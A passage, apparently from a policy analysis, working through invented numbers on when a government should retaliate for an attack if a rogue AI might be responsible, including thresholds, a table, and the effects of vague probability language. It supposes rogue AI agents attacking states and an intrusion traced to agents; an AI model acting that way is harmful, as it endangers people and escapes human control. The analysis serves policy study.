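The right-hand side is the threshold that the evidence has to pass. L includes the people killed by mistake, any war that follows, and the legal dispute over whether an honest error excuses the strike. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that before any deaths G is 1 and L is 4, so striking an innocent country is four times as bad as punishing the right one is good. The bar is then 4/5, or 0.8. If deaths raise G to 4 and leave L unchanged, the bar falls to 0.5. If they also raise L to 8, perhaps because the strike would have to be larger, the bar is 8/12, or about 0.67.

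Suppose investigators think a rival state is guilty with a probability of 0.88 and divide the remaining 0.12 among other states and criminals, without considering a rogue AI. Someone then persuades them that an AI is a quarter as likely as the rival to be responsible. The relative weights are now 88 for the rival, 12 for the other human suspects and 22 for the AI, so the probability that the rival is guilty drops to 88/122, or 0.72.

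| | G | L | Bar | Decision at 0.88 | Decision at 0.72 | Chance of a rogue AI that would stop retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | Retaliate | Hold back | 9% |
| Deaths raise G only | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | Retaliate | Retaliate | 43% |
| Deaths raise G and L | 4 | 8 | 0.67 | Retaliate | Retaliate | 24% |

Taking the AI explanation seriously prevents retaliation only when nobody has died. In both cases with deaths, the government strikes even though it believes there is a 28% chance that the rival is innocent. The last column shows how likely the AI explanation would have to be to prevent a strike. The threshold is 9% without deaths and 43% if deaths have raised only the gain from punishment.

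This result holds only if deaths raise G by a larger factor than L. If both doubled, the bar would stay the same. The assumption seems reasonable against a weak opponent, because the demand for punishment grows with every victim while the danger of hitting the wrong country stays limited. It is more doubtful against a nuclear power, where a mistaken strike could kill far more people than the original attack.

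The possibility of a rogue AI should also change L. Players in "Robot Insurgency" wanted China's help against the AI, and a government that bombed China by mistake would lose that help while the real attacker was still spreading. If this raised L from 8 to 16 in the case with deaths, the bar would return to 0.8 and the government would hold back at 0.72. The chance that the culprit is an AI is therefore a stronger reason to hold back if officials consider what help they would need from the accused state afterwards.

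The calculation treats the choice as now or never, which favours retaliation. Suppose a few more days of investigation would identify the culprit for certain. With G at 4 and L at 8, an immediate strike is worth 0.64 on average, while waiting and striking only a guilty state is worth 2.88. The government should wait unless the expected harm from delay exceeds 2.24, perhaps because another attack is likely. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it took nine days from the start of the attack to discover whose agents were responsible. A government could probably wait that long if the attacks had stopped, but a real investigation may never identify the culprit for certain.

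Leaders may not correct the probability from 0.88 to 0.72. Officials usually express their confidence in words, and in one survey experiment people responded similarly to "probably" and "almost certainly". An agency could honestly describe either probability as "likely", and the cabinet would not notice that the case had weakened.

Confusing the three kinds of blame could cause an even worse mistake. Suppose the suspected AI came from a company in the rival state. A careful government would treat the 0.18 probability of a rogue AI separately, as a reason to demand compensation or stricter control of the company. An angry one might decide that the rival was guilty whether it had ordered the attack or failed to prevent it. It would then add 0.18 to 0.72 and put the probability of guilt at 0.90. That exceeds all three thresholds and the 0.88 the government started with, so evidence that should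 have made a strike less likely would have made it more likely.
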